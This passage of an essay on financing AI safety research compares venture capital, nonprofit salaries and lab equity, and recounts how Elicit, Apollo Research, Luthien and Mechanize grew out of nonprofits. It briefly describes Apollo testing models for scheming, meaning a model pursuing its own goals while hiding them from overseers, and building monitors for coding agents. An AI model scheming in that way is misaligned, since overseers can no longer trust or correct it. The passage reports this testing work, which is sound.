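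Google had more reason to keep control once AI became central to its business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up with competitors, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over leadership of the combined unit and became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive.

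DeepMind's venture investors never took control of it, but they paid for only about three years of research. When the founders needed much more money, they got it by selling the whole company.

### Labs that raise billions without a product

Investors have since become willing to pay far more for research by companies with nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to build AI that is both safe and much more intelligent than people. By September it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to CTech. Most of the money was for computing power and staff. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the company had no revenue. In April 2025 OODA Loop reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product.

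If the valuations include the new money, these investors bought 20 percent of the company in the first round and about 6 percent in the second. Outside investors would then own about a quarter of it, assuming they had bought no other shares. DeepMind's founders had given up more than half of their company, counting shares for staff and others, to raise less than a fortieth as much money.

Safe Superintelligence has not published its investors' voting rights or board seats. Owning three-quarters of the shares would normally leave the founders and staff in control, but an investor with a small stake can still negotiate a veto. A company that spends billions on computing may also have to ask investors for more money.

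The venture firm Greenoaks led the second round with $500 million, which would buy about 1.6 percent of the company. Greenoaks can wait for a product, but to triple its money it needs the company to be worth $96 billion, or $120 billion if later rounds dilute its stake by a fifth. If the lab published excellent safety research and then sold for $5 billion, Greenoaks would lose most of its money unless its preferred shares protected it.

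Other investors may profit before an exit. Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Both companies sell computing power to AI developers, so a lab can spend the money they invest on their products.

Smaller labs have raised money on similar terms. As of 2025, Reflection AI had raised $130 million at a valuation of about $500 million, according to The Decoder. By early 2026 Flapping Airplanes, a new research lab, had raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest funders of AI safety give in a year. Venture investment in AI totalled an estimated $190 billion in 2025. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google agreed to invest.

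Loosemore would recognise these as investments in unfinished research. But the investors took less scientific risk than he had asked for, because ChatGPT and its competitors had already shown that large neural networks could do useful work and attract paying customers. They were the Sputnik that Goertzel had wanted, although they didn't help his own design. Rogers had also advised researchers to make their reputation on something else first, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, and a researcher without such a record can't expect a billion dollars for a ten-person company.

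### Whether safety researchers should take the money

The main argument for venture capital is that it can pay for research on a scale that donors rarely match. This was less obvious in the 2010s, when OpenAI raised more from donors in its first four years than DeepMind had raised from investors in three. But Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion within a year of its founding, and the computing power for research on the most capable models costs this much. A company can also approach many investors, while an AI safety charity depends on a few large donors, any of whom may change their mind.

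Webmind's collapse counts against this last point. Investors watch the same markets and often lose interest at the same time, however many there are. A company with 130 salaries to pay can't wait for them to come back. A charity with a few committed donors and a year's reserves may be safer, though it will usually be smaller.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that selling products would also hold AI researchers to account. In a 2011 conversation with Tallinn, he said that if the Singularity Institute had any special insight into AI, it ought to be able to use it to make commercial products, such as speech recognition or translation software. The profits would help, and he had no other good way to judge the researchers than by whether they could make a working product. Tallinn answered, in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, that this was like asking for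 a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use as well. He thought it was a sensible demand to make of an AGI start-up, but he cared about the final result.

Karnofsky was right that a charity can go for years without finding out whether its research is any good. But selling a product tests only the part of the research that customers will pay for. A company could sell an excellent translation program and not learn from its sales that it was completely wrong about how to control a more intelligent AI.

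The main argument against venture capital is that a fund needs very large exits. A company that makes a useful safety tool and could sell for $50 million is a failure for a $100 million fund, which would get back at most $5 million on a 10 percent stake. The fund's managers will want the company to look for a larger market, which may be in making AI more capable. Founders who keep a majority on the board can refuse, but no investor has to fund their next round.

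Founders can avoid some of this pressure by choosing investors who need smaller returns. A $10 million fund that had to triple its money could do so with one company worth $300 million, if it also held 10 percent at the exit. An angel investor has no outside backers to repay and can settle for a modest return, or none. Such investors can be enough for a safety tool that a few people can build with a few million dollars, but few individuals can fund a lab that needs billions for computing power.

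## What a researcher earns as a founder, a lab employee or a nonprofit employee

A researcher at an AI safety nonprofit earns a salary and owns no part of the organisation. A founder usually takes a lower salary but owns a large stake in a company, and that stake will probably end up worthless. Established AI labs now offer both a high salary and shares. The best choice depends partly on how much financial risk the researcher can take, because a few very successful founders raise the average far above what a typical founder earns.

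### Nonprofit salaries and their limits

In early 2011, staff of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky what they earned. Yudkowsky made about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, about $50,000, and Anna Salamon $36,000. Two researchers and the head of the fellows programme got $1,500 a month plus room and board, while the other fellows got only room and board. The institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel, so losing him as a donor could have ended several of these salaries.

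Pay at the institute, now MIRI, has risen a great deal since then. In 2022 Yudkowsky received $188,233, according to Give Freely, a directory of nonprofits. Three non-executive employees earned more, between about $208,000 and $278,000. Yudkowsky's pay tripled to $573,477 in 2023 and rose to $599,970 in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which compiles the figures from MIRI's tax returns. In 2024 the president, Nate Soares, received $236,614 and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, received $241,531, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares* and *Malo Bourgon*. Before adjusting for inflation, Bourgon earned more than the four full-time employees of 2011 combined.

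These salaries still depend on donors. MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. At the end of the year it had about $15 million left after debts, enough for three more years at the same income and spending. A nonprofit researcher doesn't face a founder's all-or-nothing risk, but has no guarantee that the job will last ten years.

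US tax regulations let a charity pay a reasonable salary, defined as what similar organisations, including businesses, would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. A charity's board can protect itself by letting only members without a conflict of interest vote on the pay, collecting figures for comparable jobs, and recording its reasons. The IRS then has to show that the salary is too high. A safety charity hiring a machine learning researcher can therefore point to what companies pay for the same skills, but a charity with thirty employees can't easily compare its chief executive's job with the same job at Google.

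The limit matters more for someone who builds a very large charity. Carol, writing for the funding platform Manifund, advised founders of AI safety projects to consider starting a company, partly because a company can pay people in equity and match market salaries with less scrutiny. In the comments, a colleague from Manifund asked whether the founder of a charity that managed $100 million a year could draw a proportionally larger salary. An employee of the philanthropic adviser Longview replied that a reasonable salary should grow with the charity, citing the Gates Foundation's chief executive, who earns $1.7 million a year. For pay much above that, a charity's lack of shares is a bigger obstacle than the limit, because companies mostly give such pay in shares.

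The Manifund commenter thought this was bad for the whole field. Founders of successful companies have money to put into the next generation of projects, whereas Joey Savoie did not get rich from creating Charity Entrepreneurship, a successful nonprofit incubator. The Longview employee agreed that companies reward extreme success much better, but doubted that the size of the reward is a good measure of merit, since many senior engineers may have contributed more than their chief executive and earned a tiny fraction as much. That objection is fair, but a researcher choosing between the two careers would still get much richer from a successful company than from a successful charity.

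### What founders earn before and at the exit

Founders draw a salary while they wait for an exit, and its size depends heavily on whether the company has a product. In *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) used 2015 and 2017 surveys of American technology companies with venture funding. Founder-CEOs of companies without a product earned an average of $85,000 a year in cash, and about 15 percent of these companies paid their chief executive less than $20,000. The average was $165,000 at companies with a product but no revenue, and over $240,000 at mature companies with more than $10 million in revenue.

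Founders whose companies still had no product after four years earned no more than founders of one-year-old companies, and few companies without a product by then survived to a fifth year. The surveys did not follow the same companies over time, so the better-paid founders might have had better companies from the start. To test this, Ewens and colleagues compared founders who had a product with only the best-paid founders who did not. The founders with a product still earned about 42 percent more.

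A product also makes the founder easier to replace. Before a company has one, about 1.2 percent of founding chief executives lose or leave the position each year while the company continues. Afterwards, about 5.8 percent do. A safety researcher who founds a company to keep control of a research programme is therefore more secure in the job before there is a product, when the pay is lowest.

Someone who already earns a lot has good reason to avoid founding a company whose product is years away. Ewens and colleagues estimated that before 2006 the financial risk may have deterred 15 percent of the top 2 percent of American earners from founding a venture-backed company. Cloud computing then allowed software companies to launch products sooner. In the industries it affected, the number of founders who had previously earned more than $225,000 rose by over 70 percent, while the number in other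 industries changed little. Founders whose AI research may take ten years to produce anything saleable still face that financial risk, unless investors pay them full salaries in the meantime.

Newer figures suggest that founders' salaries have risen. Snyder's *2026 Startup CEO Salary Report* (2026) uses the payroll records of an accounting firm's venture-backed clients. Their chief executives earned $165,000 on average. The average was $153,000 at the seed stage (the first substantial round of funding) and $216,000 after a Series B (usually the third). Pilot's *Founder Salary Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower average of $118,000 for 1,623 founders, nearly a quarter of whom had no outside funding. Those with venture capital averaged $131,000. About 9 percent of all founders paid themselves nothing, and 77 percent had other income, such as savings, consulting or a spouse's salary.

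A founder does not usually earn a higher salary than the head of a safety nonprofit. Bourgon earned more in 2024 than the average chief executive of a Series B startup in 2026, even though a startup at that stage has already raised money from investors several times. If founders do better, it is because of what they receive when their company is sold or goes public.

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) compares the cash that venture-backed founders received over about twenty years with what they would have earned in a risk-free salaried job. It assumes a flat founder's salary of $150,000 and adds the founder's share of the proceeds when the company was listed or sold. The model accounts for investors' right to get their money back first and for founders not knowing when a listing or sale would happen.

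The founders received an average of $5.8 million at exit. Almost three-quarters of them received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. Those who received anything averaged roughly $23 million, although the few largest payouts raise that figure too. Hall and Woodward calculated that, for a fairly cautious founder, starting a company was worth only slightly more than the salaried job.

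The study covers only founders who got venture capital. Roughly 1 percent of companies that want venture capital get it, according to 80,000 Hours' *The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital* (2014), and trying can take months or years of work. If the other 99 percent received nothing, the average exit for everyone who tried would be about $58,000. That figure is too low, since some companies do well without venture capital and many applicants never had a serious chance, but a researcher with an idea and no investor still should not expect $5.8 million.

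### Joining an AI lab

A researcher can get equity by joining a lab instead of founding a company. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Stock compensation made up $1.1 billion of this, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's amended stock market filing. The remaining $600 million or so covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Averaged over 5,300 employees, that is roughly $450,000 each at an annual rate, plus another $830,000 in stock.

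These averages cover the whole staff, including people who do no research, and they measure what Anthropic spends rather than what employees receive. Even so, MIRI's entire spending in 2024 would have covered only about five employees at this cost. A safety nonprofit that tried to match a lab's pay would run out of money long before its salaries reached the legal limit.

The stock can end up worth much more than the cost the company records for it, which is based mainly on the share price when the stock is granted. Anthropic gives its staff stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (promises of shares to people who stay long enough). Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the shares behind all these options and units were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s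 IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

Most employees will get far less than that. The figure doesn't subtract tax or the price of exercising their options. The restricted units alone, which are free to employees, average about $16 million, but employees will receive some of them only if they stay for years. The distribution is probably also very unequal. Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four in five employees had joined less than two years before. People who joined earlier got their options when the shares were much cheaper.

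Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Raymond's stake in VA Linux lost about 85 percent of its value during a similar wait. Anthropic has far more revenue than VA Linux ever had, but its shares could also lose value before employees can sell them.

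Early employees of a lab take some of a founder's risk. When Webmind ran out of money, its employees' shares became worthless along with Goertzel's. Large labs now pay enough that an employee whose shares collapse may still have earned several times as much in cash as the founder of a start-up without a product.

But new employees are unlikely to repeat the gains of the first ones. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so it would have to be worth $15 trillion for shares granted at that price to rise tenfold. A smaller company has more room to grow but is much more likely to fail. At start-ups, the median first equity grant to an AI or machine learning engineer rose by 31 percent between January 2024 and February 2026, according to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, while the median salary for all non-managers rose by 6.4 percent over about two years.

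### A worked comparison

An invented example shows why people can look at the same odds and make different choices. A researcher could work for a nonprofit at $150,000 a year and earn $1.05 million over seven years, or found a company, draw $100,000 a year and earn $0.7 million. The company has a 25 percent chance of paying the founder a further $4 million at an exit, a 1 percent chance of paying a further $200 million, and a 74 percent chance of paying nothing more. The last figure is close to what Hall and Woodward found for real founders.

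The founder therefore ends up with $0.7 million, $4.7 million or $200.7 million. To find the mean, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results. In millions of dollars:

Mean = 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 4.7 + 0.01 × 200.7 = 3.7

On average, the founder earns three and a half times as much as the nonprofit researcher, but half of founders earn $0.7 million or less. About three founders in four would have earned more at the nonprofit.

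The mean gives every dollar equal weight. But for someone living on the money, an extra $100,000 matters a great deal at $0.7 million and hardly at all at $200 million. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives the value of each amount of money to a particular person. From it they can calculate the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the person would value as much as the gamble.

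How quickly extra money loses its value depends on a number called relative risk aversion, written γ. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice the money. This corresponds to logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much. For outcomes x with probabilities p, the certainty equivalents (CE) are:

CE = exp(Σ p ln x), when γ = 1

CE = (Σ p x^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)), for any other γ

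With the founder's numbers, again in millions of dollars, this gives:

CE = exp(0.74 ln 0.7 + 0.25 ln 4.7 + 0.01 ln 200.7) ≈ 1.19, when γ = 1

CE = 1 / (0.74/0.7 + 0.25/4.7 + 0.01/200.7) ≈ 0.90, when γ = 2

| Measure | Nonprofit | Founder | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1.05 million | $3.7 million | Company |
| Median | $1.05 million | $0.7 million | Nonprofit |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | $1.05 million | $1.19 million | Company |
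| Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | $1.05 million | $0.90 million | Nonprofit |

The ranking changes at a risk aversion (γ) of about 1.3, mainly because more cautious people give less weight to the large prizes. The 1 percent chance of $200 million adds $2 million to the mean, but it adds only about $66,000 to the certainty equivalent when γ is 1 and about $11,000 when γ is 2. A founder with a γ of 2 would gain more from an extra $2,000 a year in salary than from that chance.

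A person with logarithmic utility is just willing to toss a coin that will either halve or double their wealth. With a γ of 2, they would refuse to risk half their wealth on a coin toss, however large the prize. Many people with a mortgage and children would refuse too.

The result also depends on the researcher's savings. If the same person starts with $1 million, they end up with a certain $2.05 million at the nonprofit. As a founder, they end up with $1.7 million, $5.7 million or $201.7 million, and the certainty equivalent with γ of 2 is about $2.09 million. The company is now slightly better, although the odds and the person's attitude to risk are the same. This is one reason other income is so common among founders, and a few years at a well-paid lab can make it easier to start a company later.

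The comparison depends just as much on nonprofit pay. To be as attractive as founding a company, a nonprofit job would have to pay about $129,000 a year to someone with γ of 2 and no savings, and $170,000 to someone with γ of 1. Bourgon's salary would be enough for either. Someone who cared only about average earnings would want about $529,000, which is less than Yudkowsky received in 2024. In this example, a founder earns more on average than a researcher on an ordinary nonprofit salary, but less than the best-paid person at MIRI.

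The lab is usually the best financial choice for anyone who can get the job. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year in cash for seven years receives $2.8 million, even if the shares become worthless. That is more than the nonprofit pays and more than either certainty equivalent for the founder. Only someone who gave no weight to the risk would choose the company, and only if the lab's shares were likely to add less than $0.9 million. A researcher might still refuse the lab's offer because of what the lab builds.

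These figures leave out tax. In the US, gains from shares held for more than a year are generally taxed less than the same amount of salary. The figures also treat money received in seven years as worth the same as money today, which makes founding look more lucrative than it is, because the founder receives most of the money late. The example starts after investors have agreed to fund the company.

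### The Anthropic founders

Seven of Anthropic's founders did far better than the luckiest founder in the example. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, and AsiaOne valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, so their total equity is worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, the seven held about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10 percent of the company. At $83 a share, this also comes to about $140 billion. Benjamin Mann has also been at Anthropic since it began, but the filing does not count him as a co-founder or disclose his stake.

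Very little of this wealth came from their salaries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). That is only 9 percent more than Yudkowsky received from MIRI the year before. Stock awards brought Dario Amodei's total pay to $18 million (KSL, *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*), still less than a thousandth of the value of his shares. Both salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026.

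The founders' stakes are also unusually equal. The largest of the seven is only about 5 percent bigger than the smallest, and Anthropic says it pays all its co-founders equally. Chris Olah, who leads research into the inner workings of neural networks, holds slightly more than the chief executive still owns. In most companies, a scientist in that position would expect a far smaller share. The Anthropic stakes therefore also overstate what a safety researcher would get as a co-founder of an equally successful company that divided its shares in the usual way.

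The fortunes of seven people with $20 billion each are almost no guide to what a typical founder will earn. These seven are well known because Anthropic succeeded, while founders whose companies closed after two years do not appear in lists of AI billionaires. Judging a gamble only by those who won it is called survivorship bias. If 99,993 founders who received nothing were added to the seven, the average for all 100,000 would still be $1.4 million.

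Hall and Woodward avoided most of this error by counting the companies that failed, but investors had already chosen the founders in their study from a much larger group, so an ordinary applicant would probably do worse. Anthropic's founders might have expected to do better than average, since they came from OpenAI and several had worked on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. That record helped them raise money that Goertzel could not have raised in 2010. Their success shows what a team with that experience could achieve at the right time, and a new graduate with an idea for a safety tool should expect much lower odds.

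The same caution applies to the salaries, because people who work for nonprofits differ from people who work for labs in their skills, interests and willingness to accept lower pay. If lab employees earn three times as much as nonprofit employees, some nonprofit researchers could triple their income by moving, but others would not get an offer. The most useful figures for a researcher are their own offers and the record of founders with similar experience and funding.

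### Why a donor may prefer the gamble

A researcher who plans to give most of the money away has reason to care more about the mean. A second $100 million would hardly change a founder's life, but it could pay for several hundred more researchers for a year. A cause with many donors can also absorb one founder's failure, while the founder's family may not be able to.

Suppose the founder in the example will give everything the company pays, whether $0.7 million or $200.7 million, to a cause that already has $1 billion. By the same formula, with γ of 2, the gamble is worth about $3.4 million to the cause, close to its mean of $3.7 million. The founder valued it at $0.90 million with the same risk aversion, which makes very little difference for the cause because the outcome is small compared with what it already has.

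Founders who share a cause can also pool their risks. If a hundred people each took the gamble, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would win the $200 million. Even if nobody did, the hundred would have about $170 million between them, compared with $105 million if they had all worked for the nonprofit. But three-quarters of them would be worse off than if they had taken the salary, and would have to accept that for the sake of the total.

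This only works if the companies don't all fail for the same reason. AI companies share investors, customers and suppliers, so a crash like the one that ended Webmind could ruin most of them in the same year. Donations may also fall short of the amounts pledged, since Gerut notes that the Anthropic pledges are not legally binding. A cautious donor would discount the $3.7 million for both reasons.

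The money a founder earns also has to make up for the research the founder does not do. A nonprofit researcher's salary comes out of donations to the cause, while a founder lives on money from investors and customers. If the two have the same living costs and give everything else to the cause, the founder leaves it $3.7 million better off on average, not counting the value of their work. For a donor who values each dollar equally, the nonprofit is the better choice only if its seven years of research are worth at least $3.7 million more to the cause than whatever the company does for safety. That is a high standard for an average project, but a single important alignment result could easily meet it. A company that speeds up dangerous AI could also do more than $3.7 million of harm.

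## Companies that came out of AI safety nonprofits

Several AI safety groups started as charities, relying on donations while it was unclear whether their research would lead to anything, and became companies with investors once they had something to sell. The donors carry the early risk, and the terms of the change determine whether their cause gets a share of any later financial gains.

### How a charity turns its research into a company

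The founders register a new company, usually a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the charity sells or otherwise transfers whatever the company needs, such as software, data, patents or a name that customers know. Staff who want to join the company resign from the charity and take jobs there.

The charity can sell its property for cash or shares, or license the software and remain the owner. Cash is safe, but the charity gains nothing more if the company succeeds. A licence can bring in royalties for years, and the charity still has the software if the company fails. If the charity had sold the software, the company's creditors could sell it to someone else, as Goertzel expected to happen with Webmind's designs. Shares are worth the most if the company does very well and nothing if it fails. Ordinary shares are also paid out only after the investors' preferred shares.

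Unfinished research software has no market price, so someone has to estimate its value. If a program has a 10 percent chance of leading to a business worth $100 million in five years, its expected value is $10 million then, or about $5 million today at a discount rate of 15 percent a year. A valuer who put the chance at 2 percent would arrive at about $1 million today.

Suppose a charity gives its software to a new company in exchange for shares, and the company will be worth $25 million once it has the software and its first investment. If the software is valued at $5 million, the charity gets 20 percent of the shares, but at $1 million it gets only 4 percent. The investors pay the same either way, so the other 16 percent goes to the founders. If the company sells a fifth of itself in each of three later funding rounds and a buyer then pays $1 billion for it, the founders get about $82 million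 for those shares. The founders are often the charity's own executives, and they know more about the software than anyone else on either side of the sale.

US tax law treats a below-value sale to insiders much like an excessive salary. Executives who buy software worth $5 million from their charity for $1 million owe $1 million in tax, and a further $8 million if they don't correct the sale in time. The rule also covers sales to a company in which insiders hold more than 35 percent of the votes. The charity's board can protect itself much as it does when setting salaries, but with an outside valuation instead of pay figures for comparable jobs.

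State attorneys general also supervise charitable property. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI decided to leave its nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit was to receive shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

These rules make it harder to take a charity's property cheaply. They don't require the new company to continue the work that donors paid for, and they hardly affect employees who leave with only their skills.

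### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a nonprofit lab that studied how machine learning could help people reason. In its early experiments, it split hard questions into small pieces and gave each piece to a different person. It later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find relevant papers and extract the main information from them. Ought tried asking for donations from the researchers who used Elicit, and it also considered selling commercial versions.

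Ought (2023) announced in September 2023 that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought's board thought that Elicit could raise money and grow faster as a company, and that the deal was financially prudent for Ought because of the shares it received.

The researchers Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision as an independent board with no conflicts of interest in the new company. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation, which is close to what a cautious lawyer would recommend. But Ought didn't publish the valuation or the size of its stake, so outsiders can't judge whether the price was good.

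Elicit raised $9 million in its first funding round. According to Data Phoenix, an AI news site, the venture firm Fifty Years led the round, and the investors included Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, and Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox. Elicit reported more than 200,000 users a month at the time, some of them at drug companies such as Novartis. Many users had employers who could pay for a useful tool, which gives a company a firmer basis than most safety research does.

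Ought, the charity, almost stopped operating and expected its operations to be "minimal for the next few years". It said it might resume them if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Until then, its shares in Elicit don't fund any research. A venture-backed company usually puts its profits into growth for years, so a charity in this position may have to wait until the company is sold or goes public, or find someone willing to buy its shares earlier.

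Elicit took over Ought's mission of using machine learning to help people find good answers to hard questions, so the board didn't see the change as giving up. The board thought it might be important to keep that ability as advanced as technology allowed. On this view, building the product was the way to pursue the mission, and keeping half the staff at the charity for other research would have weakened it. The argument is reasonable for a tool that helps people reason, but the arrangement leaves Ought's donors depending on the company's directors, who must also consider shareholders.

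### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge. It started in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations and handles administration for a project. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026).

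Apollo said it made the change mainly because AI companies wanted more of its tests and research than it thought a nonprofit could supply, and because it expected AI safety to become a large market. A new product team would build tools to monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents, while a separate research side continued to grow. Philanthropy would continue to fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

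Carol cites Apollo and Elicit as organisations that stopped being nonprofits in order to grow, and supports this move with a calculation. A donor who pays tax at 37 percent can give a charity 59 percent more than a company at the same after-tax cost, because 1/(1 − 0.37) is about 1.59. But if becoming a company adds a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold, the organisation's expected size rises by 90 percent.

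That is an average, like the one that makes founding a company look good to a founder who is indifferent to risk. Nine organisations in ten would lose the tax deduction and not grow at all. The calculation also treats a larger organisation as proportionally better, which is doubtful if the organisation grows by selling something other than its best research. But the deduction matters less to an organisation like Apollo, whose money came largely from foundations. Foundations' money is already set aside for charity, and they can fund a charitable project inside a company as long as they check how the company spends the grant.

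Apollo hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, and the company then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Ought took shares in Elicit, so Elicit's profits could still fund its cause. Apollo mentioned no shares for the nonprofit. If the price was all the nonprofit received, it has money to spend now but won't share in the gains if the company becomes very valuable.

The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y) led Apollo's first funding round too. Apollo didn't disclose the amount, but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take. The investors included Juniper Ventures and SAIF, two funds that specialise in AI safety companies.

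To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats when Apollo made the announcement, so mission directors would have one vote in three, or two in six once the board is full. The other directors could outvote them by voting together, but mission directors can still raise objections early, at board meetings, which outside donors cannot do.

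Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, and it told the foundations that supported it. Donors who gave after that warning therefore cannot fairly complain that they funded a charity and got a start-up. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but planned to spend its remaining money on related causes, such as studying scheming and building a wider field of AI testing.

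Apollo Research has continued its research so far. In May 2026 it said it was hiring for both its scheming research and its monitoring product. In September it argued that outside testers should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, because testing the finished model is too late to catch problems that arise during development. Companies can pay for such tests, but arguing for how outsiders should inspect them is closer to a nonprofit's public-interest work. The change happened less than a year ago, so it is too early to know how Apollo would divide its money if research and product needed the same engineers.

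Luthien, a smaller organisation that makes tools for people who use AI coding agents, followed Apollo's example within months. It had less choice than Apollo, because it had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It was also still waiting for the IRS to decide whether its donors could deduct their gifts, and it found grants too slow for a fast-changing market. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with the remaining grants case by case. The company didn't need to buy any intellectual property from the nonprofit, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the company. This was simple, but it meant that no outsider valued work that grants may have helped to pay for.

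Luthien relies on its founders to protect the mission. Their shares carry seven votes each, so they keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. With 20 percent of the shares, they would have 64 percent of the votes. The charter also allows for a director chosen by an independent guardian of the mission, but Luthien has postponed the appointment and set no new date. Until someone fills that seat, nobody can easily stop the founders from departing from the mission, though their votes make it hard for investors to force them to.

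### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, builds tests of what models can do, and forecasts AI's effects on the economy. In April 2025 three current and former Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Barnett had already left, and the other two planned to stay for "another month or so", according to Fortune.

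Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI labs. An environment gives a model a realistic task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and grades the result. The lab uses the grade as a reward to make the model better at similar tasks. Benchmarks like Epoch's also set tasks and grade the results, but researchers publish the scores instead of training on them. Mechanize's founders could therefore use much of what they had learned at Epoch to speed up AI progress, which Epoch measures.

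Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics thought that donors had paid for research to make AI safer, and that the founders were now using it for the opposite purpose. Epoch had received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had looked for donors and staff among people worried about AI. One of these critics also asked whether Mechanize should pay Epoch if it used Epoch's benchmarks. But the critics didn't identify any Epoch results that Mechanize had taken, and one admitted not knowing which it was using.

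The founders replied that automating work would bring rapid growth, higher living standards and new goods, and that it was better to have these soon. Besiroglu put the possible market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly the world's total wages. Barnett thought most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists. Their defenders pointed out that the three had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had also become less worried about AI risk and favoured faster development, but he stayed at Epoch because he thought its work did more good.

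Much of the dispute is about what Epoch had promised. If donors paid for accurate data about AI, they got it, and what employees do after leaving is the employees' own business. If Epoch raised money by presenting itself as a safety organisation and its leaders then changed their minds, donors could fairly ask for unspent money back. Epoch had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, long enough for views to change. Its defenders have the better case on broken promises, since nobody produced a promise that Epoch had broken. Mechanize could still be bad for the world, because a company that teaches models to do every job will probably also help them do AI research, the development many safety researchers fear most.

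Mechanize's founders resigned from Epoch and started a separate business, as any employee may. The company was not a spin-off in the legal sense, and neither organisation announced that Epoch had sold or licensed anything to it or received shares in it. A charity can keep its code and private data, and sue if a former employee takes them, but it can't own what its staff know. In California, where Mechanize is based, employers generally can't enforce a contract that stops people from working for a competitor.

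Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, as Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), so the investors bought less than 2 percent of the company and the founders and staff kept nearly all of it. In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 people and license its technology, without buying the company. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026).

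If Epoch had held 5 percent of Mechanize, and Google's $1.5 billion had gone to shareholders in proportion to their stakes, the charity would have received $75 million. Epoch had no legal claim to a stake, and asking for one could have made it look like a partner in a business that many of its supporters opposed. Because a formal spin-off can be worth this much, a charity whose staff have skills that AI labs want may still prefer to negotiate shares before they leave.

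### OpenCog and Singularity University

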